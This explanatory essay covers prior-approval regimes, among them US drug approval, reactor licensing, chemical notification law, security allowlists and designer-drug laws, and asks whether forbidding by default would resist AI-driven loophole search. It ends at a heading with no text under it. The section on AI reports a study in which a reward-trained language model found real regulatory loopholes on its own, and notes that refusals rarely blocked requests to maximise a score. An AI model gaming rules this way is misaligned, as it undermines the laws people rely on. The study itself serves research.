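# Prior-approval and licensing regimes that forbid by default

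## What it means to forbid by default

A prior-approval regime makes every act within a defined class unlawful until an official body approves it. Drug approval, nuclear reactor licensing and building permits all work this way. Most law instead allows people to do anything that no rule forbids. The two differ in their default rule, which is the legal status of an act that nobody has yet ruled on.

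Suppose a company synthesises a new chemical that could be used in a migraine tablet or as an additive that makes paint dry faster. Its country screens medicines but not paint additives. The company cannot lawfully sell the tablet until it has paid for trials, sent the results to the drug regulator and received approval. If the regulator never answers, the tablet stays illegal to sell. The company can start selling the paint tomorrow. If officials later suspect that the additive harms painters' lungs, they have to gather the evidence and write a rule, and the paint can stay on sale until they finish. A legislature may have good reason to treat the two products differently, since people swallow tablets and only breathe near paint. But nobody knows more about the chemical in the paint than about the chemical in the tablet, and the lack of evidence blocks only the tablet's sale.

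In this example, the drug regulator is the approver and the company is the applicant. The legal definition of a medicine sets the perimeter, which is the limit of what needs approval. Paint is outside the perimeter, so it stays lawful by default. Even a strict regime forbids by default only within its perimeter, which someone has to define. Such regimes are common. According to *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State* in The Regulatory Review, American local, state and federal agencies issue millions of permits that let businesses do what the law would otherwise prohibit.

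### The maxim and its opposite

The permissive default follows an old legal maxim that everything not forbidden is allowed. Many lawyers think the state itself should follow the reverse rule, that everything not allowed is forbidden, even though that rule sounds authoritarian. Article 2 of the Czech constitution contains both rules. Citizens may do anything the law does not forbid, while the state may use its power only in the cases and ways the law specifies.

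In the best-known English statement on the subject, Mr Justice Laws held that private persons may do whatever the law does not prohibit, whereas a public body needs positive law to justify each thing it does. The case arose when Somerset County Council banned stag hunting on land it owned, where the Quantock Staghounds had regularly hunted. Tan (1994) recorded in *Law Report* that Laws quashed the ban because a council managing land under the Local Government Act 1972 could not act on moral objections to the hunt. A private landowner could have banned it for any reason or none. The Court of Appeal upheld the result on narrower grounds.

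Not everyone accepts that public bodies may do only what the law authorises. In *Was Entick v Carrington a Landmark?*, Endicott re-examines the 1765 case that supporters of this principle usually cite. Men acting on a warrant from the Secretary of State had entered John Entick's house and taken his papers. Lord Camden found no law that allowed this and ruled that "the silence of the books is an authority against the defendant". Endicott reads the ruling narrowly. The men needed a legal excuse because they had committed a trespass, as anyone would, and the ruling did not extend to official acts that wrong nobody. A year later, Camden advised the government that it could ban wheat exports by proclamation, without a statute.

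Endicott also doubts that anyone could write a list of executive powers that constrained officials and still let them do everything worth doing. Nobody could list in advance everything a private firm may do, either. Under prior approval, the approver adds to the list case by case, while applicants wait.

### What changes when the default flips

Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, called the two approaches "standard setting," in which a firm operates freely until an agency tells it to do better, and "screening," in which the firm must get permission first. Huber thought American law relied on screening far too much, and his account of how screening works is useful partly because he was looking for its drawbacks.

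The burden of proof moves, to begin with. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets standards for American workplaces, tried to reverse the burden for substances that cause cancer in test animals, so that employers would have to prove any exposure safe. Its limit on benzene followed the same thinking. In 1980 the Supreme Court refused to go along: OSHA had to show a "significant risk" before it could regulate. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no such duty when it turns down a new food additive. It can simply answer that it does not know whether the additive is safe. Screening therefore admits only what is "acceptably safe", in Huber's terms, and standard setting excludes only what is "unacceptably hazardous". Many substances are neither, on the evidence anyone has, and for those the default settles the matter. (The strong form of the precautionary principle,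 which Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects as paralysing, would put the burden on everyone who creates a potential risk.)

Whoever carries the burden of proof also pays for the evidence. Huber imagines a pesticide that needs $20 million in tests and would earn its maker $19 million. The maker never applies, however safe the pesticide is, and the approver never learns that it existed.

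The default also determines whether a firm gains or loses from delay. An applicant for approval loses money every month that the approver takes, because its research earns nothing while its patents run down, so it has a reason to hurry the decision. A firm facing a possible new standard gains from every month of delay and has a reason to obstruct the decision. Huber remarks that the delay may last forever if the firm has a good lawyer. Delay can harm the public under either default: workers go on breathing the dust while an agency litigates, and patients go without a good drug while an approver deliberates.

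Prior-approval regimes can treat a regulator's silence as either approval or continued prohibition. The United States has tried both rules for new industrial chemicals, which makes it the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. The U.S. Code (2011) barred anyone from making a new chemical without notifying the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days beforehand. *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* recounts that from 1976 to 2016, a company could go ahead if the EPA raised no objection in that time. Congress amended the statute in June 2016, and the U.S. Code now also requires the EPA to review the notice and make a determination before the company can proceed. EPA's *Day 90 Report* (2016) explains that if the agency misses its deadline, it refunds the fee but still owes a decision, and the company must keep waiting.

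The amendment kept the notice, the agency and the 90-day review period, but the results changed considerably. The EPA had 334 notices under review on the day the law changed and had to judge every one by the new test. About three months later, it had found 22 of the chemicals "not likely to present an unreasonable risk". Companies had withdrawn 8 notices, and 13 had turned out to be incomplete or invalid. The EPA had paused the review period for the remaining 291 at the companies' request. The amendment also required the EPA to act when a lack of data was the only thing against a chemical. Before 2016, it would have dropped such a chemical from review.

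The change was incomplete, though. Companies still did not have to run any particular safety test before sending a notice. They only had to hand over the information they already had, and the EPA often had to estimate a chemical's risks from similar substances and expert judgement. The agency's silence no longer meant approval, but much of the work of producing evidence stayed with the agency. A law that requires official consent may therefore still leave the approver to gather evidence that the applicant could have supplied. The American choice is not settled either. E&E News' *Enthusiasm lacking for Senate Republican TSCA offering* calls the approval process "plagued by delays" and describes a Senate draft that would narrow the review. Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026) dates that draft to February 2026.

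Some legislatures require approval but treat the approver's silence after a deadline as consent, an arrangement known as deemed approval. Once the deadline passes, the applicant can proceed without a decision, as American companies could with new chemicals before 2016.

### Prior approval and its neighbours

Several other kinds of law also make a person go through an official, a form or a court before acting, and people often call them all licensing. They differ in what must happen before the act is lawful.

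| Regime | What the law requires before the act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | Nothing will do, since no official can grant permission | Biological weapons under the 1972 convention |
| Prior approval | An approver examines the case and consents | A new medicine |
| Notification | The actor tells an agency and may proceed unless the agency objects | New industrial chemicals in the United States before 2016 |
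| Registration | The actor puts its details on an official list, and officials do not judge the merits | A food business in England |
| Self-certified conformity assessment | The maker checks its own product against legal requirements and declares that it complies | Many toys that carry the CE mark in the European Union |
| Liability after harm | Nothing, but a victim can sue afterwards | A dog that bites a neighbour |

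Huber gives the example of a dog that bites a neighbour. Courts compensate that neighbour but not the others who merely lived near the dog. Liability therefore responds to proven harm, at a time when everyone can also see what good the activity did. Prior approval comes before there is any harm to prove.

A statute's wording is a poor guide to which regime it creates. Before 2016, the American chemicals law said that no person may manufacture a new chemical unless certain conditions were met. That reads like a prohibition, but in practice a company needed only to send a notice and wait. The word "permit" also misleads. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines a permit as an agency's discretionary, judicially reviewable permission to do what a statute would otherwise prohibit, and places permits on a spectrum between complete exemption and complete prohibition. General permits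 are near the exemption end. The agency writes one permit for a whole category of activity, without considering a particular applicant, and anyone who fits the category may act unless the agency withdraws the approval. Some general permits require a notice of intent, and others require no contact with the agency at all. A specific permit starts from prohibition, and the agency studies one applicant's proposal before it consents. Only the specific permit forbids by default in the sense used here. An agency can move from specific permits towards general ones without any change in the statute, by asking for less and less information.

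Approvals also differ in what they attach to. Approval of a product, such as a pesticide or an aircraft design, covers every copy, whoever buys it. A licence can instead attach to a person or a site. A Hong Kong ordinance, quoted in a judgment on the legal database BAILII, provides that "No person shall hawk in any street except in accordance with a licence". The by-laws under it license the hawker, and nobody reviews the hawker's individual sales. An approval can also cover a single act, such as putting up one building on one plot. Aviation combines these approaches: regulators certify the type of aircraft, license the pilot, and require the pilot to get clearance before each take-off at a controlled airport. Each approach leaves different things unreviewed. Regulators who approve a product learn little about what buyers plan to do with it, and those who license a person leave later acts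 to that person's judgement. Approving single acts leaves the fewest gaps but produces by far the most paperwork.

### Why the question arises for AI

Proposals to reverse the default for AI are a few years old. Malgieri and Pasquale (2022), in *From Transparency to Justification*, observed that policymakers presume a firm's AI to be lawful and investigate only on suspicion. They proposed "unlawfulness by default" instead. Developers would assess and certify their own systems, and would need a regulator's approval before launching any that the assessment showed to be high-risk. They were worried about systems that discriminate, manipulate or make mistakes. A newer argument is based on what users might do with an AI.

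A loophole is a way to do what a law aims to prevent without breaking its text. Finding one has usually taken expensive lawyers, and the LessWrong essay *Can we rely on law* argues that many areas of law work only because most people cannot afford the search. A capable, obedient AI could do the search for its principal, the person, firm or government whose instructions it follows. The principal would give it the rulebook and a goal, and ask for every legal route to that goal. If the rulebook lists forbidden acts, anything its drafters failed to imagine is lawful, and the principal needs only one such route. If it lists approved acts instead, the principal must apply for permission before using a route the drafters didn't foresee. *Can we rely on law* therefore counts a "forbidden unless permitted" licensing regime among the most effective ways to reduce loopholes, together with extensive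 monitoring.

There is decent evidence that AI can find loopholes. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built simulations of 32 real sets of rules whose loopholes the authorities had later closed. They took the fixes out, showed a language model the original rules and the scoring system, and trained it by rewarding plans that scored well. Whenever a loophole worked, they added a patch to the rules. Although nobody asked the model to look for loopholes, it found the ones behind 61% of the historical fixes, and about 91% of the strategies it produced matched a real one. In a simulation of airline ticketing, one plan combined "hidden city" tickets, where the traveller gets off at the stopover because the longer journey costs less, with hand luggage only and no frequent-flyer number, to make it harder for the airline to notice. The plan involved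 nine of the ten loopholes on the researchers' list. When they ran five of the simulations for 100 rounds of patching, the best scores levelled off early, but the model kept finding new loopholes, many of them worded to comply with the latest patch.

The model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open-weight system from 2025, and sampling many answers from it without any training recovered 54% of the fixes. Refusals offered little protection, because models often declined a blunt request for loopholes but almost never declined to maximise a score. However, the institutions were simulated, and a second AI judged which strategies counted as matches, though it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 test pairs. In tax, where the rules run to hundreds of thousands of pages, *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2026) reports that a model came up with an apparently new avoidance strategy.

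There is much less support for the other half of the argument, that a list of approved acts would withstand such a search. Liu and colleagues did not compare the two defaults, and one of their simulations comes from inside a prior-approval regime. The first loophole the model found was in the Hatch–Waxman Act, which governs the approval of generic drugs in the United States. Makers of brand-name drugs could stack one 30-month stay on another to delay a rival's approval, until Congress limited them to a single stay per application in 2003. *Can we rely on law* itself describes exporters who redesign goods to fall under a more lenient list, and licence holders who build up capacity for a harmless purpose and then switch to a military one. The claim to test is therefore that a principal with a tireless and obedient AI would find fewer usable gaps in a regime that forbids by default than in a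 list of forbidden acts, counting the gaps both in the regime's perimeter and in the approvals it has already granted.

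## How drug approval and reactor licensing work

American drug approval and reactor licensing both prohibit an activity by default and make the applicant produce most of the evidence for allowing it. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) use the term "approval regulation" for regimes like the one for drugs, in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before some later step, such as selling a product, and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take that step. Approval regulation requires both testing and the power to refuse. A city that caps the number of taxis can refuse new ones but doesn't use tests to decide, while a law that only makes firms publish test results gives the regulator no power to stop a sale.

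### The prohibition and the way in

Section 355 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, *New drugs*, forbids anyone to ship a new drug in interstate commerce unless an approval is in effect for it. The Secretary of Health and Human Services formally holds the power to approve drugs and delegates it to the FDA. The prohibition on reactors, in the U.S. Code's *Atomic Energy Licenses* (2015), is broader. It forbids anyone to "manufacture, produce, transfer, acquire, possess, use, import, or export" a reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A company can therefore synthesise and store a new drug without asking the FDA, but it needs a licence to own a reactor even if it never switches the reactor on.

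A prohibition like this makes evidence hard to get, because a company has to give a drug to people to learn whether it works in them, and that usually means shipping it to doctors in other states. The drug statute therefore exempts drugs that qualified experts use solely for research. The company sends the FDA its trial design, the results of its animal tests and details of how it makes the drug. It can start the trial 30 days later unless the FDA orders a "clinical hold". The FDA can also halt a trial that is already running if it finds an unreasonable risk to the people taking part. So a company can start a trial if the FDA does not respond, even under a regime that many people regard as the strictest kind of prior approval, but it cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

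Reactor law has no such exemption. A university needs a licence even for a small research reactor, although the statute directs the NRC to regulate research reactors as lightly as safety and national security allow.

### From animal tests to a new drug application

Companies test a drug on animals first. Frances Kelsey, who began reviewing drugs in 1960, described the standard early test in an oral history for the FDA. Researchers gave single doses of different sizes to groups of rats, mice or dogs and looked for the dose that killed half of them. They chose that measure over the dose that killed every animal, or the smallest dose that killed any, because a few animals in a group are always unusually hardy or sensitive. Longer studies at several doses showed which organs the drug harmed, so that doctors would know which ones to watch, such as the liver.

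Human trials come in three phases. In Phase I, a few dozen healthy volunteers take the drug while researchers look for basic toxicity. Phase II trials give it to patients with the disease, usually a few hundred at most, to get a first idea of whether it works and at what dose. Phase III trials enrol several hundred to several thousand patients and usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. (Cancer trials often begin with patients, since many cancer drugs are too toxic to give to healthy people.)

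A company can ask the FDA to agree in advance to the size and design of its main trials. The FDA must put any agreement in writing. Once testing has begun, the FDA can change the terms only if the company consents or a senior official identifies a scientific issue that is essential to judging the drug. Without this rule, a company could spend years on a trial and then learn from the FDA that it should have measured something else.

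The results go into a new drug application, the dossier the FDA uses to make its decision. It contains full reports of the company's studies, the drug's ingredients and composition, the manufacturing methods, any samples the FDA asks for and the proposed label. One application that Kelsey reviewed in 1960 filled four volumes, each about as thick as a big-city phone book. By the time she gave the interview, applications filled 150 to 200 volumes.

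The statute lists seven grounds for refusal, and several of them do not require the FDA to find anything wrong with the drug. The FDA must refuse if the company's tests were inadequate, if the results do not show that the drug is safe, or if there is too little information to tell. It must also refuse if there is no "substantial evidence" that the drug has the effects claimed on its label, meaning adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. The FDA may accept a single such trial if other evidence confirms it. If none of the grounds applies, the FDA must approve the drug. A company that disagrees with a refusal can ask for a hearing and then go to a federal appeals court, which must accept the FDA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

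The FDA approves a drug for the uses and doses on its label, and it often requires the company to run more trials after the drug goes on sale.

### How silence stopped counting as consent

US drug approval dates from a disaster in 1937, when a Tennessee company sold an untested liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The drug was dissolved in a poisonous relative of antifreeze. FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's own history, reports that more than 100 people died, many of them children. Congress then passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Until 1962, however, a company could still sell a new drug without any official decision in its favour.

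Under the 1938 Act, an application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless officials refused it or postponed the date, and they could postpone it only to the 180th day. Congress later adopted much the same rule for industrial chemicals and kept it until 2016. The 1938 Act already put the burden of proof on the applicant, because officials had to refuse an application if they found too little information in it. But if no official read the application in time, it took effect whether or not the applicant had met that burden.

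There was some reason to worry that FDA would miss the sixty-day deadline for acting on an application. According to FDA's *Part III*, companies had filed 13,000 applications by 1962, an average of more than 500 a year. When Kelsey arrived, about a dozen medical officers were reviewing them, some of them half-time. Reviewers got a reminder on the fifty-ninth day, but Kelsey had heard that an application once went through because somebody forgot about it.

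Kelsey's supervisors gave her the application for thalidomide in September 1960 because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy. The drug was already popular in Europe, and the American applicant, Merrell, hoped to have it on sale by Christmas. Kelsey and two other reviewers, a chemist and a pharmacologist, each found gaps in the application. Many of the doctors' reports, she recalled, were "more testimonials than scientific studies". In November, just before the 60 days ran out and the drug would have been approved automatically, she wrote to Merrell that the application was incomplete. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* explains that the letter neither approved nor rejected the drug, but started another 60 days. Merrell sent more material, but the reviewers found more gaps and used the same loophole to put off automatic approval, so the application was still pending a year later.

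Early in 1961, Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about painful nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for some time. She asked Merrell whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, since a fetus might be exposed to it for months. Merrell had studied its use only in late pregnancy. In November 1961 the German manufacturer took thalidomide off the market after reports of birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March. Clarke writes in *50 Years* that thousands of children in Europe were born with shortened, missing or flipper-like limbs.

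The 1938 law kept thalidomide off the American market, even with its automatic approval provision, partly because the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, was obstinate. The law's research exemption worked much less well. The Act left the conditions for the exemption to regulations, and the FDA knew little about who was testing which drugs. Merrell gave Kelsey the names of 30 or 40 investigators, but it had sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors and told some of them not to worry much about keeping records. About 20,000 patients took the drug, at least 207 of them while pregnant, and 17 of those women later reported babies with deformities.

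The U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962), passed in October, changed the default in only a few words. The 1938 Act had barred the sale of a new drug unless an application was effective, and the amendments instead required "an approval of an application". The FDA had 180 days to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing, and the drug stayed off the market if the FDA missed the deadline. The amendments also tightened the research exemption. The FDA could now demand animal results before any human trial, signed undertakings from the doctors involved, and records of what happened to patients. Doctors had to get their patients' consent, with some exceptions.

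The 1962 law is best known for requiring proof that a drug works, but that requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been calling for stricter drug laws for two years before the thalidomide scandal revived his bill. The requirement also applied to drugs already on sale. Congress told the FDA to assess the efficacy of all drugs introduced since 1938, and the U.S. Supreme Court (1973) noted that the FDA had to withdraw earlier approvals for drugs that lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness.

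### Reactor permits, licences and certified designs

The FDA can use a trial on a few thousand patients to judge every tablet of a drug that a company will ever make. A utility, by contrast, may build only one or two reactors in a generation, and each takes years and costs billions of dollars. The NRC therefore has to choose between judging a plant that doesn't exist yet and waiting until the owner has already spent the money to build it.

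The older route, in Part 50 of the NRC's regulations (title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations), requires two approvals. A company first applies for a construction permit with a preliminary safety analysis. The NRC can grant the permit while parts of the design are unfinished, as long as it has reasonable assurance that the company will resolve the open safety questions before the plant is complete. Late in construction, the company submits a final safety analysis and applies for an operating licence. The owner therefore risks building most of a plant it can't operate. The Long Island Lighting Company got a construction permit for its Shoreham plant in 1973 and a full-power operating licence in 1989, but by then it had agreed to close the plant after a long dispute over whether Long Island could be evacuated.

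Part 52, which the NRC adopted in 1989, moves most of the deciding to before construction and lets different applicants settle different questions:

- A **design certification** approves a standard reactor design. The NRC writes the design into its regulations, any utility can then use it, and opponents of a particular plant cannot normally reopen what the certification settled.
- An **early site permit** settles whether a location is suitable, before anyone commits to building there.
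- A **combined licence** authorises a company to build a particular plant and to operate it if the finished plant passes a list of checks. The list is part of the licence from the start.

Companies can also choose a third route, Part 53, which took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes Part 53 as less prescriptive than Parts 50 and 52, which remain available, and easier to adapt to reactors not cooled by ordinary water.

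Vogtle Unit 3, in Georgia, went through the whole Part 52 sequence. It uses the AP1000, a Westinghouse design that the NRC certified in 2006 and approved in a revised form in December 2011. In an emergency, the AP1000 cools its core by gravity and natural circulation, without powered pumps. The evidence that this works came from calculations and scale models, including one at Oregon State University that was a quarter of the real height, rather than from a staged accident in a full-size reactor.

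Southern Nuclear, which operates the plant, applied for a combined licence in March 2008 and received an early site permit in August 2009. The NRC had to hold a hearing whether or not anybody objected, and did so in 2011. It loosened the procedure for these mandatory hearings in April 2026 with a rule called *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026). The commissioners approved the licence four to one in February 2012. Gregory Jaczko, the chairman, voted against it because he wanted a binding commitment that the plant would make the safety changes prompted by the Fukushima accident before it started operating.

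The licence tied Southern to the certified design in great detail. In 2012, inspectors found that steel bars in the reactor's foundation did not match the design, and Southern had to get the licence amended before it could pour the concrete. By the summer of 2022, Southern had completed all 398 checks in the Unit 3 licence. The NRC confirmed in August that the plant met the criteria, which allowed Southern to load fuel. Unit 3 began commercial operation in July 2023.

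The statute forbids the NRC to issue a reactor licence if it thinks that doing so would be "inimical" to national security or to public health and safety. It also requires operators to agree to follow the NRC's safety standards and to hand over technical information. Unlike American drug approvals, which have no expiry date, commercial reactor licences are limited by statute to 40 years from the date the NRC authorises operation, though the NRC can renew them.

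### Inspection and withdrawal

Both agencies keep monitoring what they have approved. The FDA inspects factories and collects reports of side effects, which companies have had to record since the 1962 amendments. The NRC stations inspectors at operating plants, and every reactor licence requires the operator to notify the agency immediately of an accident that could release radioactive material above the permitted limits.

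Regulators can withdraw an approval after granting it. The FDA must do so if new evidence shows that a drug is unsafe, if the evidence no longer shows that it is safe or that it works, or if the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact. The burden of proof therefore does not simply pass to the FDA once a drug is on sale. But the FDA must first give the company notice and a chance to be heard, and the company can usually keep selling the drug in the meantime. Only the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend an approval immediately, on finding an imminent hazard to public health, and the Secretary cannot delegate that power.

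Kelsey remembered withdrawal as "quite a tedious procedure" and saw that as a good reason to resolve every problem before approval. Withdrawal can still be slow. In 2019 a large trial found that Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, did not work. FDA staff proposed withdrawing it in 2020, the manufacturer contested the proposal, and the approval ended in April 2023. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) concludes that an approver has the most power before a product reaches the market, and that the FDA's ability to act drops significantly afterwards.

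The drop is probably smaller for reactors. A reactor stays in one place, with NRC inspectors on site, and the NRC can order it shut down. It did this at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

### Why the tests and the veto need each other

An agency that could only require tests would have to catch and punish every firm that ran them badly. Under approval regulation, a firm that runs a bad trial may have nothing to sell. Carpenter and Ezell argue that an agency's power to write rules about testing depends heavily on its role as gatekeeper, because it needs the results to make its decision and so has a reason to check how firms produced them. The AI Now Institute similarly argues that large technology companies can budget for fines, whereas a drug company cannot pay to skip approval and still sell legally. Approval also depends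 on testing, since an agency without test results would have to guess.

The veto also makes firms test more than they otherwise would, because the approver usually wants stronger evidence than the firm would need to start selling. Suppose a company thinks its drug has a 60% chance of working and would sell it at those odds without running a trial, but the approver wants 95%. A trial detects a working drug 90% of the time and wrongly passes a useless one 5% of the time. Of 100 such drugs, 54 of the 60 that work would pass, as would 2 of the 40 that don't. A drug that passes therefore has a 54 in 56 chance of working, or about 96%, which is enough for approval. If the company had started from 40%, a pass would have raised the chance only to about 92%, and the company would have needed a second trial. The FDA doesn't apply a single number like this, but the logic is the same.

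Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost of such a regime comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision. The experiments also produce knowledge that nobody would otherwise have paid for. The AI Now Institute cites legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's view that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

A drug company also has to think about its next application. It earns more from new drugs than from old ones, partly because patents expire, so its future profits depend on approvals it does not have yet. Carpenter and Ezell argue that this gives even a profitable company a strong incentive to behave well toward the approver, since a good reputation can make approval more likely and faster. A company caught hiding one drug's side effect can expect reviewers to read its next application more suspiciously. If they are right, the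 incentive is weaker for a firm with a single product or one about to leave the business.

Merrell's case shows that the incentive can fail even with a repeat applicant. The company had other business with the FDA, and its representative had been on good terms with the staff before Kelsey arrived. But in May 1961 Kelsey wrote to complain that Merrell had not been forthright about thalidomide's effects on nerves, although the FDA never established that the company had been negligent. In the same period, Merrell used falsified animal data to win approval for MER/29, a cholesterol drug, and in 1964 it pleaded no contest to criminal charges. Concern for its reputation with the approver restrains a firm only if it expects the approver to find out about misconduct, and the FDA of 1960 relied largely on what applicants chose to send.

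Few utilities apply for new reactors often enough for the next application to matter much. But they still depend on the NRC after they get a licence, because a plant needs licence amendments during construction and operation, and a renewal to run beyond its first term. Southern Nuclear had to go back to the NRC repeatedly for amendments to finish Vogtle.

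## Why reversing the default closes loopholes

Checking an idea against a list of banned acts takes only time, while prior approval requires an application for each idea.

### The arithmetic of searching

Suppose a legislature bans a long list of harmful acts, and somebody checks variants of those acts against the list. Each variant has a small chance, p, of being harmful and yet missing from the list. If the variants are independent of one another, the chance of finding at least one gap after checking n of them is

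1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n checks turn up nothing. With p at 0.001, a lawyer who checks 100 variants has about a 10% chance of finding a gap. A searcher who gets through 10,000 has a chance above 99.99%. Better drafting helps surprisingly little. If the legislature halves p, the chance of success after 10,000 checks is still 99.3%. To bring it down to 10%, the drafters would have to make gaps a hundred times rarer.

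Under prior approval, searching alone gains nothing. The searcher needs a false approval, which means sending the approver a harmful proposal and hoping for a mistake. If the approver wrongly approves a harmful application with probability q, and reviews m of them independently, the chance of at least one false approval is

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

With q at 0.01 and 100 applications, the chance of at least one false approval is 63%. The approver in this example makes mistakes ten times as often as the drafters leave gaps. Prior approval still does better, because nobody can file 10,000 applications as easily as they can check 10,000 ideas. Each application needs evidence and an official to read it, so the protection depends partly on how many applications the approver can review properly. With five applications, the chance of a false approval is about 5%.

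Real variants are not independent. A drafter who overlooked one way of dodging a tax probably overlooked a dozen similar ones, and a well-worded ban may cover hundreds of variants at once. If the 10,000 variants fall into 100 families, and the drafters either cover a whole family or miss all of it, the search amounts to only 100 independent tries and the chance of success drops back to about 10%. But a good searcher raises p by looking where the drafters were probably careless.

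Applicants also choose what to submit. An approver might wrongly approve 1% of harmful applications picked at random, but an applicant can pick the proposal whose dangers the approver's tests are least likely to reveal, and can use the approver's objections to revise it after a refusal. If that raises q from 0.01 to 0.05, 20 applications give about the same chance of success as 100 did before. Approvers can learn too, and a reviewer who has refused a firm four times will probably read its fifth application with more suspicion.

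The arithmetic also assumes that the approval requirement covers everything harmful and that everyone obeys the law. Where the requirement doesn't apply, such as under the exemptions in food, device and chemical law, searching for unlisted variants works as well as ever. Someone willing to break the law can also go ahead without finding a gap or getting approval.

### Fail-safe defaults and allowlists

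Computer engineers have argued for a reversed default since at least 1965, when E. Glaser suggested that a computer should refuse access unless somebody has granted it. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed the idea as "fail-safe defaults" among eight design principles for secure computers. Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, credits those principles with shaping decades of security research. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to get in and people inside may use only in an emergency.

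Saltzer and Schroeder thought that the designers of any large system would give some parts of it too little thought, and that it was safer if nobody had access to those parts. They also noticed that mistakes are easier to detect when access is denied by default. A mistake then tends to lock out someone who should have access, and that person complains until somebody fixes it. When access is allowed by default, a mistake tends to let in someone who should be kept out, and nobody may notice. Legal loopholes can also go unnoticed, since people seldom report one they are profiting from. False refusals are harder to spot in law than in computing, though, since a firm like Huber's pesticide maker never complains to anybody.

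The modern version of forbidding by default is the allowlist, a list of the programs a computer may run or the connections it may accept. The computer blocks everything else. Traditional antivirus software instead uses a blocklist, comparing each file with samples of known malicious programs. Malware writers respond by altering a program until it no longer matches, and they can automate this to try a huge number of versions with almost no effort. An allowlist stops the altered versions even if nobody has seen them before. It does much less against an intruder who misuses a program already on the list, such as an administrator's scripting tool.

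Refusing access isn't always safe, either. Massacci argues that security designers have always taken the 1975 principle to mean denying access by default, and that this may no longer be enough for cars and planes. A car that ignored its brake pedal because it couldn't verify the signal would be very dangerous, despite being very secure.

A computer can enforce its own default by running only programs on the allowlist. The law can't do this with drugs, because a drug has the same effect on the body whether or not anyone has approved it.

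### How chemists outran the lists

The makers of "legal highs" began searching for gaps in drug law on a large scale in the mid-2000s. The UK's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 controlled drugs by their molecular structure, and an advisory council had to gather evidence of harm before the government added a new one. *Deaths from Novel Psychoactive Substances in England, Wales and Northern Ireland* (Deen, Claridge and colleagues) describes how underground chemists used the wait to alter molecules slightly and produce compounds the law did not cover. The changes appear in some of the drugs' names. The "5F" in 5F-MDMB-PINACA, a synthetic drug that acts on the same brain receptors as cannabis, stands for a fluorine atom at the end of a five-carbon chain.

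Governments could not ban new drugs as fast as they appeared. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) shows that Europe's drug monitoring agency received reports of 48 new substances in 2011 and 101 in 2014, when the rate was about two a week. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Have legislative changes curbed use of 'legal highs'?* put the European total at almost 700 by the time the review came out. In New Zealand, classifying a drug could take up to two years after an expert committee had recommended it. The Ministry of Health's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2013* (2018) estimated that the country had 200 to 300 unregulated psychoactive substances by 2013. The UK and New Zealand both introduced quick temporary bans in 2011, and New Zealand used them on 22 compounds in two years, but officials still had to identify each compound first.

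The United States, New Zealand and the UK have all passed laws to cover molecules that nobody has listed yet.

| Law | Status of a new molecule | Route to lawful sale |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drug schedules | Lawful until officials add it | None needed |
| US analogue law, 1986 | Lawful unless it is too similar to a listed drug and meant for people to consume | None in the analogue law, though a medicine with FDA approval is not an analogue |
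| New Zealand, 2013 | Unlawful | Prove to an approver that the product is low-risk |
| UK, 2016 | Unlawful to supply for people to consume | None, unless an exemption covers it |

### The American analogue law

The United States extended its list without reversing the default. The U.S. Supreme Court's *McFadden v. United States* (2015) explains that the 1986 Act requires courts to treat a substance intended for human consumption as if it were on the strictest schedule when it is "substantially similar" to a listed drug. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. McCray and Criminal Sentences for Fentanyl Analogue Offenses* describes the test as similarity in either chemical structure or effect, though many federal courts have required both. A seller may not know whether the Act covers a new molecule until a jury decides.

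Sellers looked for gaps in this wording as well. Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts" with names such as "Alpha" and "No Speed", and compared them to cocaine and methamphetamine. According to publicdefenders.us, he also labelled them "not for human consumption", a phrase taken from the Act. Midpage's *United States v. McFadden* records that a jury still found him guilty on all counts in January 2013. The Supreme Court sent the case back in 2015 because prosecutors had to prove either that he knew the law controlled what he was selling or that he knew the features that made it an analogue.

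The government stopped relying on case-by-case arguments about similarity for fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid. It put the whole family of related substances on the strictest schedule, and Congress made that permanent in July 2025. The Congressional Research Service counts several thousand substances in that family. Nobody approves substances under the analogue law, so there are no approvals to count, and the law was passed too long before the designer drugs of the 2010s to allow a clean before-and-after comparison.

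### New Zealand's approval route

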